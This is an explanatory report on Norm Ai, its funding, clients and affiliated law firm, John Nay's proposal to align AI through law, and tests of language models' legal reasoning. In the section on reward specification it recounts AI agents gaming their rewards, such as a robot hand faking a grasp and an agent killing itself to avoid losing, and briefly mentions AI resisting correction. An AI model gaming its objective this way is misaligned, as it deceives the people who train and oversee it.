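# Norm Ai and John Nay's proposal to align AI through law

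## Norm Ai's founder, funding, clients and law firm

Norm Ai (legally Nomos Ai, Inc.) is a New York company that sells software for legal and compliance work, mostly to large banks, insurers and asset managers. John Nay, a researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) and law, founded it in July 2023. Its core product turns a regulation, or a firm's own policy, into software that reads a document and flags passages that may break the rules. Since November 2025, an affiliated law firm, Norm Law LLP, has used the same technology to do legal work for outside clients. Before starting the company, Nay argued in "Law Informs Code" that AI systems should learn from law what people want of them, and the company presents its business as a step in that direction.

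A large language model ("model" for short) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. An AI agent uses a model to carry out a task over several steps, and it can operate other software as well as answer questions. Compliance review means checking that a document or action follows the law and the firm's policies. For example, compliance staff at an asset manager check a fund brochure for misleading claims before investors see it. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act as the people it serves and society want.

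Norm Ai claims to work on both compliance and alignment with one tool. In its seed-round announcement, Norm Ai (2024), the company notes that the number of restrictive words in the US Code of Federal Regulations rose from 400,000 to more than a million over 50 years. Its compliance agents, which it has called "Regulatory AI Agents", are supposed to take on some of the resulting work. On its company page, Norm Ai adds that a small group of people should not choose the values that AI embodies, that law reflects society's collective will, and that agents built from regulations could therefore come to oversee other AI agents. Banks and insurers pay for the compliance use today. The oversight use is newer, and much of the company's relevance to AI alignment depends on it.

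### Nay's career before Norm Ai

Nay did AI research as a doctoral student at Vanderbilt University, with funding from the US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. Nay then held a postdoctoral fellowship at New York University (NYU) and was affiliated with Harvard, according to Stanford Law School's biography, *John Nay*. It also says Nay created the first AI course at NYU's law school, though The Org's *John Nay*, a career listing, describes the course as a joint effort.

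Nay's companies also dealt with legislation or regulation. Skopos Labs used machine learning to estimate the chance that a bill before Congress would become law, and GovTrack, a website that follows Congress, published the estimates beside the bills. Brooklyn Investment Group, where Nay was founding chief executive, made AI-based investment software and raised $20 million in equity. It had a subsidiary registered as an investment adviser with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Such an adviser must run a compliance program and owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with loyalty and care. So Nay had already led a business subject to the kind of rules that Norm Ai's agents now apply. Nuveen, the asset management arm of the retirement provider TIAA, bought Brooklyn in July 2025. By then TIAA's venture fund had been a shareholder in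 Norm Ai for about a year.

Nay did academic work as a fellow at CodeX, Stanford's center for legal informatics, the computational study of legal information and reasoning. Nay led a project there called "A Legal Informatics Approach to AI Alignment". An older Stanford Law School profile lists Nay as simultaneously a CodeX fellow, chief executive of Norm Ai and chairman of Brooklyn.

### Funding

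Norm Ai has announced five investments. The last column of the table adds up the announced amounts, for comparison with the company's stated totals.

| Announced | Amount | Lead investor | Total stated by the company | Sum of announced amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (seed) | $11.1 million | Coatue | none | $11.1 million |
| June 2024 (Series A) | $27 million | Coatue | more than $38 million | $38.1 million |
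| March 2025 | $48 million | none named | $87 million | $86.1 million |
| November 2025 | $50 million | Blackstone | more than $140 million | $136.1 million |
| July 2026 (Series C) | $120 million | Khosla Ventures | more than $260 million | $256.1 million |

Coatue is a technology investment firm. Blackstone is the world's largest manager of alternative assets such as private equity and real estate. Khosla Ventures is a venture capital firm that was the first institutional investor in OpenAI. The July 2026 round valued Norm Ai at $1.2 billion.

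The stated total exceeds the sum by about $4 million. Coverager's *Norm Ai raises $120 million at $1.2 billion valuation* gives total funding as $256 million, which matches the sum. Most of the difference, about $3 million, appeared between March and November 2025. In a letter about the Blackstone investment, Nay (2026) also announced money from Henry Kravis, a founder of the private equity firm KKR, without giving the amount. A personal investment of about $3 million from Kravis would explain the increase, but this is a guess.

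Press reports differ in other details. Gräsberg (2026), in *Norm AI tar in mer pengar*, a Swedish report that relies on Law.com, put the 2026 round at $130 million. The company announced it as $120 million, and Fenwick, the law firm that represented Norm Ai in the deal and also invested in it, gives the same figure. The *Law Gazette* columnist Goodman called Blackstone's $50 million "Series C", but the company uses that label for the later round.

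The valuation is modest for a legal AI company. LawNext's *Norm Ai Hits Unicorn Status With $120M Series C* (2026) compares it with Harvey's $11 billion and Legora's $5.6 billion. Harvey and Legora sell tools to lawyers, while Norm Ai sells agents to financial institutions and, through its affiliate, competes with the law firms that buy from Harvey and Legora. Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, has ruled out competing with law firms, arguing that the market for supplying all of them is larger than the market open to a single firm.

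Norm Ai plans to spend the new $120 million on hiring, more areas of legal practice and supervisory agents, which check what other AI agents do. Of these, supervisory agents are closest to Nay's academic proposal, but the company has not said how much it will spend on them.

### Clients, and what the assets figure measures

The company names few clients. The legal technology site LawNext reported in November 2025 that Blackstone's legal and compliance group uses the software to review regulated content. Matt Harris, a partner at Bain Capital's venture arm, said Bain Capital runs "internal regulated workflows" on the software but did not say which ones.

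Otherwise the announcements describe clients by type. At the seed round these ranged from Fortune 100 companies to small businesses; later announcements mention large institutions. According to Norm Ai's Series A announcement, business staff at insurers and asset managers use the product to run a first check on material they want to publish, the software explains what might be wrong, and compliance staff then finish the review "in minutes, not days". In January 2026 the company added a tool for due diligence questionnaires, the long lists of questions that investors send to a fund manager before committing money. Its agents pick answers from a bank of approved ones, or draft new answers from approved data, and a person reviews the result.

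The number Norm Ai repeats most often is its clients' assets under management. Craft Ventures put the total at more than $18 trillion in a post about its investment in the company. Norm Ai said $30 trillion in November 2025. On its newest website, which shortens its name to Norm, the company says on the About page that its compliance platform serves institutions with more than $35 trillion, and on the home page that institutions managing over $50 trillion trust it. The home page figure may be higher because it also counts the law firm's clients, but the site doesn't explain the difference.

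Whichever figure is right, it measures the size of the clients, not how much they use the product. Blackstone manages over $1 trillion and would add that whole sum to the total whether one team used Norm Ai to check ten brochures a month or every department relied on it daily. A single new contract with a very large asset manager could raise the total by trillions. The figure is evidence that big, heavily regulated institutions have been willing to sign up, which is an achievement for such a young company, but it doesn't indicate how many there are, what they pay or how well the agents perform.

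Norm Ai's funding announcements give no revenue, client count or error rate for the agents. Nay's letter mentions "1,000s" of deployed agents, but this counts what the company has built, and one client may have many agents. Nay declined to tell Bloomberg Law how many clients Norm Law had (*Former Sidley Leader Embraces 'Future,' Joining AI Law Firm*, 2026).

What remains is testimony, and nearly all of it comes from people with a stake in the company. Both of the named clients, Blackstone and Bain Capital, are investors. Several institutions have a third tie as well, because their executives advise Norm Ai:

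| Institution | Invested in Norm Ai | Use of Norm Ai or Norm Law on record | Executives who advise Norm Ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackstone | yes | content review; legal services from Norm Law | chief technology officer; global head of compliance |
| Bain Capital | yes | internal workflows; Norm Law as counsel on deals | none listed |
| New York Life | yes | not specified | chief information officer; chief compliance officer |
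| Vanguard | yes | not specified | head of corporate systems |
| TIAA | yes | not specified | chief operating, information and digital officer |

John Stecher, Blackstone's chief technology officer, is an example of how these roles overlap. The Series A announcement presented his praise for Norm Ai's "speed of execution" as an investor's comment, and he also sits on the company's AI Agent Advisory Committee.

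The praise may still be accurate. Large financial firms often invest in suppliers they already like, and a firm that uses a product every day knows more about it than an outsider. Blackstone has also invested repeatedly, which is slightly stronger evidence than a friendly quotation. But an investor gains when the company's reputation rises, regardless of how well the software works. The statements are also general. In 2024 the investors spoke of potential, and by 2026 Harris was calling the model "proven", still without giving a figure for time saved, violations caught or violations missed. An independent trial on documents with known faults would be better evidence than all these statements together.

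### How Norm Law works

Norm Law launched in November 2025 as a New York law firm for institutional clients, mainly in finance. Its AI agents write first drafts, and its lawyers supervise the agents, review the drafts and are responsible for the advice. Lawyers also build the agents, which Norm Ai calls legal engineering. They come from large firms and learn to turn a legal task into an agent, using in-house tools that at first required no programming. Norm Ai had more than 35 of these lawyers when the firm opened. It had 50 by the following April, and Nay (2026), in *legal quants on wall st*, wrote that none of them had written code before joining.

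Norm Ai and Norm Law are separate entities because of American rules on who may own a law firm. New York's Rules of Professional Conduct, like those of nearly every other state, forbid lawyers to practice for profit in a firm in which a non-lawyer holds any interest, or to share legal fees with non-lawyers. The rules are meant to keep investors from influencing a lawyer's judgment. Blackstone and Khosla Ventures can therefore own shares in Norm Ai, a technology company, but not in Norm Law. The small print on Norm Ai's web page *We build the interface between law and AI* describes Norm Law as an independent firm and Norm Ai as its supplier of technology and services, and adds that Norm Ai gives no legal advice.

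Arizona offers another route by licensing "alternative business structures", law firms that non-lawyers may own. The legal AI company Eudia opened one in 2025. Eric Dodson Greenberg, who sits on a Eudia advisory board, expects AI companies to build many such competitors to traditional firms, as he writes in Bloomberg Law's *AI-Native Firms, Built by Private Equity, Will Strain Legacy Model* (2026). The article loosely describes Norm Law as "backed by" Bain Capital, Blackstone and Vanguard, which are backers of Norm Ai. Outsiders often conflate the two, and the American Arbitration Association's *What is an AI-Native Law Firm?* introduces Nay as chief executive of both.

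The separation also determines who is liable. A software vendor can usually limit its liability for product mistakes by contract, but a law firm owes its clients competent work and faces malpractice claims if it fails to provide it. LawNext concluded that the arrangement puts the company's AI "directly on the hook" for quality, though the duty to the client legally falls on Norm Law and its lawyers. The arrangement still tests Norm Ai's technology more than compliance software alone would, because lawyers who could lose their licenses must sign what the agents draft. When the firm opened, LawNext also considered it uncertain how bar regulators would view such heavy use of agents.

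Mike Schmidtberger became chairman of Norm Law in January 2026, and partners from Brown Rudnick and Cadwalader joined at about the same time. Schmidtberger had chaired the executive committee of Sidley Austin, one of the largest US law firms, from 2018 until he reached that firm's age limit in 2025. In May Norm Law added a practice for start-ups and venture capital, led by two new partners. Chowdhry (2026) reported in *Norm Law* that one of them had been general counsel of Bain Capital Ventures, which invests in Norm Ai and is a client of Norm Law. The firm opened a Washington office in August, according to LawFuel's *AI Law Firm Norm Law Opens DC Office* (2026). The jobs site Built In NYC's *Norm Law* lists 65 employees.

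Norm Ai has also lost staff to a law firm. In November 2026 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, an international firm with about 2,700 lawyers, hired a team of Norm Ai's legal engineers to build AI workflows and train its staff (Stenlund, 2026, *Advokatjätte värvar AI-specialister*). If legal engineering is Norm Ai's main advantage, other firms can evidently gain some of it by hiring the company's engineers.

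### Who gains from the pricing

Blackstone's role has drawn the sharpest comment. LLRX's *When Your Biggest Client Starts Eating Your Firm* notes that Blackstone paid the law firm Kirkland & Ellis $101.3 million in 2024 and $87.8 million in 2025, sums that are public only because a Kirkland partner sits on Blackstone's board. Late in 2025, Blackstone invested $50 million in Norm Ai and began helping to design Norm Law's services for its own use. It is thus paying to create a rival to its own lawyers. The article warns those lawyers more than it criticizes Blackstone, and predicts that they will lose routine work first, such as fund formation, due diligence and contract markup.

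Greenberg's column gives the economic reason. Large firms sell senior partners' judgment along with a lot of repeatable work by junior lawyers, and the repeatable work earns much of the profit. A competitor that takes only that work can hurt them without matching their best partners. Schmidtberger expects to "coexist very comfortably" with the big firms and says that Norm Law frees them for more innovative work. He and Greenberg agree about which work moves but differ on whether the big firms can afford to lose it.

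So far there is little evidence that they are losing it to Norm Law. The drop in Kirkland's fees does not show that they are, since Norm Law existed for only the last weeks of 2025 and such fees rise and fall with the number of deals.

The company answers the charge by saying that clients should want such a rival. In its Series C announcement, Norm Ai (2026) argues that a firm billing by the hour earns less when AI makes it faster, and that a company selling access to a model earns more when clients use the model more. Norm Law says it charges for outcomes, so savings from AI "can flow directly to the client".

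Hourly billing does reward slowness, but charging a set price doesn't by itself pass savings on to clients. If Norm Law charges a set price for a finished piece of work and its agents halve the cost, the firm can keep the saving as profit, and it will pass the saving on only if clients can bargain or go elsewhere. Blackstone can do both, but a smaller client may not be able to. A set price also gives the firm an incentive to spend too little time on review, the step that makes its agents' drafts safe to use. A Norm Law advertisement for a billing job still includes reviewing lawyers' time and expenses, which may mean that some clients pay by the hour or only that the firm tracks its costs.

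Blackstone gains as a client if prices fall and as a shareholder in Norm Ai if profits rise. The other clients share only the interest in lower prices.

### From compliance software to professional services

Norm Ai has described its business more broadly each year. In early 2024 it was automating regulatory compliance. By March 2025, Norm Ai (2025) offered a platform for both legal and regulatory requirements and suggested that it could later monitor AI agents more broadly. On its latest website, the company describes itself as a builder of "AI-native professional services firms", of which Norm Law is the first.

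Nay argues in a founder's note on that site that adding agents to an existing firm yields little, because its procedures exist to coordinate people. He expects new firms designed around agents to do better, and several kinds of firm sharing the same clients to do better still. A law firm comes first because the work is demanding and the owner of the technology can directly measure its quality, volume and cost, while outsiders lack those measurements.

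Alignment is less prominent in this account than it once was. In July 2026 Nay still named two aims, to align legal services with the client and to align AI with human values, and he called law the "most legitimate encapsulation" of those values. The founder's note bases its case on productivity and human control over what agents produce, and does not mention law as a source of values for AI.

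## Nay's argument that AI should learn human goals from law

In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) made the full case for law as a source of values three months before founding Norm Ai. He argued that AI systems should learn what people want from statutes, court opinions and contracts, and from the methods lawyers use to interpret them. The title plays on "Code Is Law", Lawrence Lessig's phrase for the power of software to govern behavior on the internet.

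Law Informs Code treats the law as information about human goals. Nay separates this proposal from two more familiar subjects. The first, which he leaves out of the article, is how to enforce the law on AI systems or the people behind them, for example by deciding who pays when a self-driving car hits someone. The second is how AI can improve legal work, which covers most of Norm Ai's current business.

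Law-following AI, a proposal by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, is closer to Nay's. O'Keefe wants AI systems to rigorously obey a defined set of human laws, as if those laws applied to them the way they apply to a person. Nay wants obedience too, but an AI assistant could obey every law and still book a flight that its user hates. He thinks contract law also offers methods for working out what the user meant.

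*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) brings both proposals into one field. Its 17 authors, who include O'Keefe, describe three ways to use law in AI design: as a set of rules to follow, as a method of reasoning about unclear instructions, and as a model for relationships of trust. O'Keefe's work is mainly about following rules and Nicholas Caputo's is about legal reasoning, while Nay's article covers all three.

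### Why nobody can write down every goal

Nay's argument begins with how developers train AI agents. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns to prefer those that earn the most. The formula that sets the rewards should capture how much people value each action in each state of the world. Nay holds that nobody can write this formula in full, because the combinations of states and actions are practically endless. Training also covers only a few of these combinations, so the agent meets most situations for the first time after its release.

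Agents exploit whatever the formula leaves out. Researchers tried to teach a robot hand to grasp a ball, using rewards from a person watching through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. In a simulated game, an agent killed itself at the end of the first level so that it couldn't lose in the second. Such faults are easy to fix afterwards, but the experienced researchers who trained the hand did not foresee this one. Nay also cites findings by Alexander Pan and colleagues that more capable agents often score higher on the formula and lower on what its designers wanted.

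This much is hard to dispute, but developers don't have to write the formula by hand. They can ask people to rate an AI system's behavior and train the system on the ratings, as companies already do with language models. Nay answers that raters are biased, inconsistent and bad at predicting an action's consequences, and that their opinions carry no authority. He would keep the method but get the feedback from lawyers, of whom the US has more than 1.3 million.

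Nay's argument is about describing goals correctly. In a footnote, he sets aside AI that seeks power or resists correction as a separate safety problem. An AI that resisted shutdown could be dangerous even if its developers had described their goals perfectly.

### Rules, standards and the speed-limit experiment

People who write contracts and statutes face the same difficulty, because they can't foresee every situation that the contract or statute will apply to. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compared AI goals to incomplete contracts in 2019, and concluded that developers mainly need to build AI that can replicate human thought processes. Nay adopts the comparison but looks for help in the tools and records of the law.

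The most important of these tools is the standard. A rule, such as "do not drive faster than 60 miles per hour", fixes its conditions in advance, while a standard, such as "drive reasonably", leaves the judgment until someone applies it. A rule gives its author more control over the outcome in situations the author thought of, but it can go badly wrong in others. Nay's example is a driver who keeps to the speed limit and reaches the hospital too late to save a passenger. The standard covers that case even though nobody listed it. Many laws mix the two. Drunk-driving laws in many US states, for example, set a blood alcohol level above which a court must find the driver intoxicated, and leave lower levels to judgment.

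Even a simple rule needs more interpretation than it appears to. Nay cites an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce simple speed limits. The programs issued significantly different numbers and types of citations for the same real-world driving data. A speed limit doesn't specify, for instance, whether ten minutes of speeding is one offense or several, or whether one mile per hour over the limit deserves a ticket.

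The experiment is good evidence that people cannot simply copy the law into code. It is weaker evidence in favor of standards, because the programmers did not try to encode one. If 52 people had tried to program "drive reasonably", they would probably have disagreed at least as much. Nay would have an AI learn a standard from many past decisions rather than have people program it. For people, rules take a lot of work to write and little to follow, while a standard leaves everyone unsure whether an act will comply. Nay expects that teaching an AI model a standard and testing the result would take a lot of work, but that the model could then apply the standard to any number of new situations with little more.

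Vagueness is still a problem, since judges disagree about what is reasonable. Kolt and colleagues reply that all instructions in ordinary language are vague, including the documents in which AI companies describe how their models should behave, and that lawyers at least have established ways of dealing with vagueness. They give the example of an AI system whose general instructions include "respect privacy" and which is then asked to unmask anonymous social media accounts. The system could look at similar past cases and consider the purpose of the privacy instruction. Caputo develops this use of legal reasoning, which can help even when no particular law applies.

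### Fiduciary duty as a model for AI

Nay wants law to help an AI serve its user and keep it from harming everyone else. To help the AI serve its user, he treats the user's instructions as an incomplete contract and fills the gaps with standards. The standard he develops furthest is fiduciary duty, which binds trustees, company directors, investment advisers and others who hold power over someone else's affairs.

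A fiduciary must put the other person's interests first, unlike a party to an ordinary contract, because that person usually knows less and has less control. Nay sees the same imbalance between people and AI. For an AI, the duty of care would mean doing the job competently, which includes learning what the person wants. The duty of loyalty would mean faithfully pursuing that person's goals, and it matters more as AI systems become more capable and independent.

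Developers could also borrow more specific rules from fiduciary law. Any gain from a fiduciary relationship belongs to the client unless the two agree otherwise, so a fiduciary who wants a share has to disclose the opportunity and ask. Nay suggests that an AI trained on this default would tend to disclose such opportunities too. Fiduciary duties also vary in strength. A trustee owes far more to a beneficiary than a stock index publisher owes to investors, and Nay would place stronger duties on more advanced AI.

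One weakness of the comparison is that human fiduciaries can lose money, clients and licenses, and an AI can't unless someone builds in an equivalent. Nay sees an advantage in leaving enforcement out. People often hide their preferences while negotiating, or calculate whether they would gain by breaking a contract, and he thinks a user and an AI could avoid both. But this holds only if the AI has no competing aims of its own, and the duty of loyalty is meant to produce such an AI.

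### Why Nay adds public law

An AI that is perfectly loyal to its user could still be bad for everyone else. Nay writes that success with contracts and standards alone would probably make the world less safe, other things being equal, because it raises the risk that AI will maximize the welfare of a small group of powerful people. Some users would also tell their AI to harm someone. He expects research on making AI serve individuals to speed up general AI capabilities more than research on teaching AI public law would.

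Extending the AI's loyalty to everybody would not solve this, because people want incompatible things. Someone would have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and philosophers and economists have not agreed on a method. Nay's solution is public law, meaning the statutes, regulations and other law that govern what people owe to society. Legislatures and courts have already made those decisions, though imperfectly, and an AI can learn from the results what it should not do to others. Contracts and fiduciary standards would help shape the reward that the AI pursues, while public law would limit its actions.

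### Law or ethics as the source of values

Nay's argument depends on public law recording a society's values better than the alternatives. He compares it with surveys, with crowds of people who label situations as right or wrong, and with the beliefs of AI developers. He argues that none of these has an authoritative way to turn many opinions into one answer. Democracies have one, because they gather preferences, settle on laws, and change the laws as opinion shifts. Nay concedes that law partly reflects who has held political power, but he considers it the most democratic record available.

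Nay ranks ethical theory lower for a similar reason. Philosophers have not agreed on a theory precise enough to build into a machine, and no institution can settle their disputes the way courts settle legal ones. He would keep ethics as a secondary effort, to guide AI where no law applies or where the law is prejudiced.

That concession gives ethics more than a secondary role, because ethics then determines when to trust the law. Not all unjust laws conflict with a constitution, and an AI needs an idea of justice from outside the law to recognize those that don't. Law and ethics are also difficult to separate in practice. On some theories of law that Kolt and colleagues discuss, judges interpret statutes in light of moral principles such as fairness, so the legal reasoning that Nay wants AI to learn may already contain a good deal of ethics.

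Kolt and colleagues take injustice more seriously than Nay does. They write that a well-aligned AI must clearly refuse to follow laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about a lawful tax that harms a minority too weak to change it. An AI that chose which laws to obey might prevent some injustices, but would also undermine the equal application of the law. One possible answer is to align AI with international human rights law, which would give it legal grounds for rejecting some national laws.

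### Gaps, borders and AI's influence on law

Law also omits much of what people value. Legislators mostly deal with conduct that is disputed or seriously harmful, so few laws may reflect values that nobody disputes. No statute requires patience with a confused stranger, and most everyday lies are legal. Nay answers that the absence of a law is itself useful information. It is useful but ambiguous, because legislators may have wanted to leave people free, relied on custom, or never thought of the case. An AI would need knowledge from outside the law to tell which.

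Kolt and colleagues accept this limit. They call legal alignment a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI, meaning it is necessary but not sufficient. Nay goes further and wants law to be the core framework for alignment. The weaker claim is easier to defend, though even it needs exceptions for unjust laws.

Another gap arises because legislators write laws for people and expect only partial enforcement. Some conduct that is harmless when one person does it becomes harmful when a vast number of AI agents do it at high speed. Perfect obedience can also do harm. For example, a self-driving car that never broke the speed limit would make the same mistake as Nay's driver on the way to the hospital.

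Nay acknowledges that his article's focus on US law is a limitation. An AI system may have a developer in California, servers in Ireland and a user in Brazil whose request affects someone in Japan. Kolt and colleagues list all of these locations as possible grounds for choosing which country's law to apply, and leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose. Lawyers have principles for resolving such conflicts, which an AI could combine with location data and databases of national law. Legitimacy is a harder problem because the Brazilian user, unlike American voters, has no say in American law. Nay's democratic argument also gives little reason to treat a country's law as a record of what its people want if the country has no free elections.

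An AI that understands law well could also help to change it. If AI systems wrote the laws from which AI systems learn, those laws would no longer record human values. Nay therefore insists that only people, acting through democratic government, should make law, which for him includes proposing bills, issuing regulations, judging cases and systematically enforcing the law. He had reason to think about the risk, since his paper *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* had appeared in January 2023. But this is a principle for people to follow, and nothing in the training he proposes would enforce it. Kolt and colleagues think AI systems are increasingly likely to draft legislation and judicial opinions, and they compare the danger to industries capturing their regulators. Much like Nay, they suggest limiting the role of AI in lawmaking and leaving consequential decisions to people.

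### Court records as training data

Finally, Nay argues that law is a practical source of training data, because courts and regulators have left millions of decisions in digital form, often with reasons. He describes a system that converts court opinions into training examples, each containing a situation, an action and the court's view of the action. In an example from a case about M&T Bank's employee retirement plan, the system labeled the bank's appointment and removal of committee members "unsure". It labeled the bank's expansion of its own fund offerings "negative", because the bank had added six expensive, poorly performing funds from a company it had bought. With enough such examples, an agent could in principle learn how a fiduciary should behave.

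Nay also values courts because they can end a dispute. Judges regularly decide cases about technology that they don't fully understand. Nay argues that assessing AI by its grasp of law would let people judge systems more intelligent than themselves, whereas nobody has the authority to grade a superhuman answer to an ethical question. He proposes that developers demonstrate an AI's legal understanding before release, and that the requirements increase with its abilities. A simple system would only have to perform its narrow task as agreed. A more capable one would have to apply standards such as fiduciary duty, and a highly independent agent would have to understand all the public law relevant to its work.

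However, court records are a biased sample. Most disputes never reach a judge, and Nay himself warns that many historical decisions reflect prejudice or partisan politics, so someone has to choose which ones to use. Judges also rule long after the event, on evidence that the parties supply. An AI that acts thousands of times a day, or hides what it has done, would strain a court far more than an unfamiliar technology does. An AI that passes a test of legal understanding also may not obey the law.

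### From embedding law to specialized legal systems

A later, shorter version of the article, *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, fits Norm Ai's business better. Nay signs it as the company's founder and chief executive. Stanford Law School's website lists the paper under October 2025, though he may have written it earlier.

The later version keeps much of the 2023 wording, with some changes. In 2023 Nay's most ambitious goal was to embed legal concepts and standards "into AI". He now wants to embed them into "specialized Legal AI and Regulatory AI systems". He is also more cautious. He once called public law a "high-fidelity lens" on society's values but has since dropped "high-fidelity". In 2023 he wrote that law "uniquely fulfills" his criteria for an alignment framework, and he now writes that it "uniquely has the potential" to address the problem.

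Nay had already considered separate AI systems for legal understanding. In a footnote to the 2023 article, he allows developers to demonstrate legal understanding in a specialized system that guides the main AI. In another, he discusses "AI Guardians", which Amitai and Oren Etzioni proposed in 2016 as oversight programs that would keep other AI programs within the law. Nay said at the time that his proposal differed from theirs because it focused on AI systems demonstrating their own legal understanding, but his later version is closer to the Etzionis' proposal.

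This makes the proposal much easier to carry out for a company like Norm Ai, which doesn't train the leading models but can build a separate system to check their work and update that system when the law changes. The drawback is that the main AI's goals stay the same. If the 2023 plan had worked, legal standards would have influenced everything an AI did. A separate system can review only the work it receives, and its verdicts matter only if the main AI, or the people who run it, must act on them.

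## Tests of how well language models apply the law

Both versions of Nay's proposal need a model that can apply the law correctly. Nay began testing whether models could do this before he founded Norm Ai, in three experiments from the first half of 2023. The models he used are now obsolete, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the design of the experiments shows what he counts as legal understanding.

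### Nay's three experiments

The experiment closest to Law Informs Code concerns fiduciary duty. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), Nay started with more than 18,000 US court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of this duty, and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. An OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, turned each opinion into a series of steps like those in the M&T Bank example. Nay then dropped the opinions that had produced doubtful results, leaving just over 500 with a median of seven steps each.

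In the test, a model was given the situation and the action and had to predict the court's view. Positive and negative views were about equally common, so a program that always gave the same one of these answers would have scored about 50%. The best model scored 78%. The oldest, curie, scored 27%, probably because models could also answer "unsure", which was never correct in the scored cases.

The 78% score is weaker evidence than it looks because text-davinci-003, the model that achieved it, also generated the labels. The score therefore partly measures the model's consistency with its own earlier output. Some descriptions also reveal the court's view. One step in the M&T Bank case states that the bank "failed to monitor the Plan's investments", so a reader could guess the verdict without knowing fiduciary law. Nay called the results provisional, and paralegals were still checking the labels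 when he published.

The lobbying experiment was closer to a test of reading comprehension. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) asked models whether a bill in Congress was relevant to a company. He gave them the bill's title, summary and subjects, and the company's description of its business from its annual report. The bill was irrelevant in most of the 485 bill-company pairs, so always answering "no" would have scored 70.9%. The better model got about 20 more pairs right than that.

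| Experiment | Always giving one answer | curie (2020) | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary duty | about 50% | 27% | 73% | 78% |
| Relevance of bills | 70.9% | not tested | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The tax experiment was the most careful of the three. *Large Language Models as Tax Attorneys* (Nay, Karamardian and colleagues, 2023) used code to generate multiple-choice questions with random names, facts and amounts, along with the correct answer, an explanation and a citation to the relevant law. Models therefore could not have memorized the questions, and the answer key did not have to come from a model. The test had 100 questions of each of seven types.

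In one question, Zahra owns property with a tax basis of $33,000, the amount the tax system treats as her cost. Zahra dies when it is worth $41,000 and leaves it to Dylan, who later sells it for $37,000. US law resets the basis to the value at death, so the right answer is a loss of $4,000, which GPT-4 chose. Another option was a gain of $4,000, the result of subtracting Zahra's basis from the sale price.

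The team tried four OpenAI models, from the original GPT-3 to GPT-4, and varied the help they received:

- **Legal text.** A model received nothing, four passages that a search program considered relevant, the exact passage that settled the question, or a law professor's lecture notes. More relevant text generally improved accuracy a little. GPT-4 did clearly better with the exact passage than with the search results.
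- **Worked examples.** Three sample questions with answers helped GPT-4 a great deal and weaker models less consistently.
- **Step-by-step prompting.** Asking for reasoning before the answer helped GPT-4 but did not reliably help the others.

GPT-4 did best when it was given both the exact passage and examples, and reasoned step by step. The choice of model mattered more than any of this help, and each newer model beat the one before. Nay and colleagues chart the accuracies without listing them, and conclude that even the best setup fell short of a tax lawyer, who should get nearly all such questions right. The gap in accuracy between passages found by search and the exact passages is relevant to Norm Ai because finding the right law is a separate task from applying it. An agent built to check one regulation avoids part of the work of finding the law, since its builders choose the text in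 advance.

The 2023 paper predicted that such progress "will have profound implications" for legal practice. The version the Royal Society published, *Large language models as tax attorneys* (Nay, Karamardian and colleagues, 2024), changed "will" to "could" and limited the prediction to areas of law similar to tax.

### Legal reasoning in late 2026

Nay also co-authored LegalBench (2023), a large collection of legal reasoning tasks that testers still use to compare models. In Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), an October ranking by an independent testing company, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 leads with 88.56%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 87.03%. Models released many months apart score so similarly that LegalBench no longer measures progress well.

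Longer tasks leave more room for improvement. Harvey, the legal AI company, has written 120 private tasks that resemble a junior lawyer's assignments. In a similar public task, an agent receives a folder of contracts from a company for sale and must report which contracts restrict a change of ownership. AI judges grade the report against a list of criteria, and the agent passes only if the report meets all of them.

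In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the best system, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, passes 20.8% of the tasks and meets 94.4% of the criteria. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon passes 27.08% of the tasks and meets 96.3% of the criteria. The results are not comparable because the two runs use different judges and only Artificial Analysis gives zero to work with a seriously misleading fabrication.

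Small error rates add up over a long task. If a task had 30 criteria and an agent met each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all 30 only about 21% of the time. A draft that misses one or two criteria may still be very useful to a lawyer who plans to check it. For work that nobody checks, the strict score is more relevant, although it treats a trivial omission and a disastrous one alike.

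A model that does well on short legal questions may still do poorly on long tasks. Claude Fable 5.2, a successor to the LegalBench leader, passes 7.2% of the long tasks in Artificial Analysis's run and 5% in Vals AI's. Neither ranking includes Norm Ai's agents, so buyers can't use them to judge whether the company's legal engineering improves on the underlying models.

Most of these tests have an answer key, but Nay's proposal relies heavily on standards, which often have no single right answer. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco tested the most common legal standard, reasonableness. They asked 500 people and 26 models about 25 quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs. The models' answers were roughly in line with the average human answer. This is encouraging for Nay, because statutes don't specify what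 amount is reasonable.

However, the models' answers varied much less than people's did, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Their answers also favored governments and corporations more than people's did, and were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues regard these findings as preliminary, and survey answers are not court decisions. But if the pattern holds, an AI that applies "reasonable care" could present one group's view as society's. Nay makes the same objection to relying on the beliefs of AI developers.

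### Norm Ai's study of consistency

In April 2026, Norm Ai (2026) launched the Legal AGI Lab to study how AI agents can operate within the law. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most tasks.) One of its studies measures how often a model reaches the same conclusion on a legal question. Norm Ai's *Building the frontier of Agentic Law* gives these results:

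| Model line | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 88% (Opus 4) | 94% (Opus 4.6) |
| Claude Sonnet | 80% (Sonnet 4) | 90% (Sonnet 4.6) |
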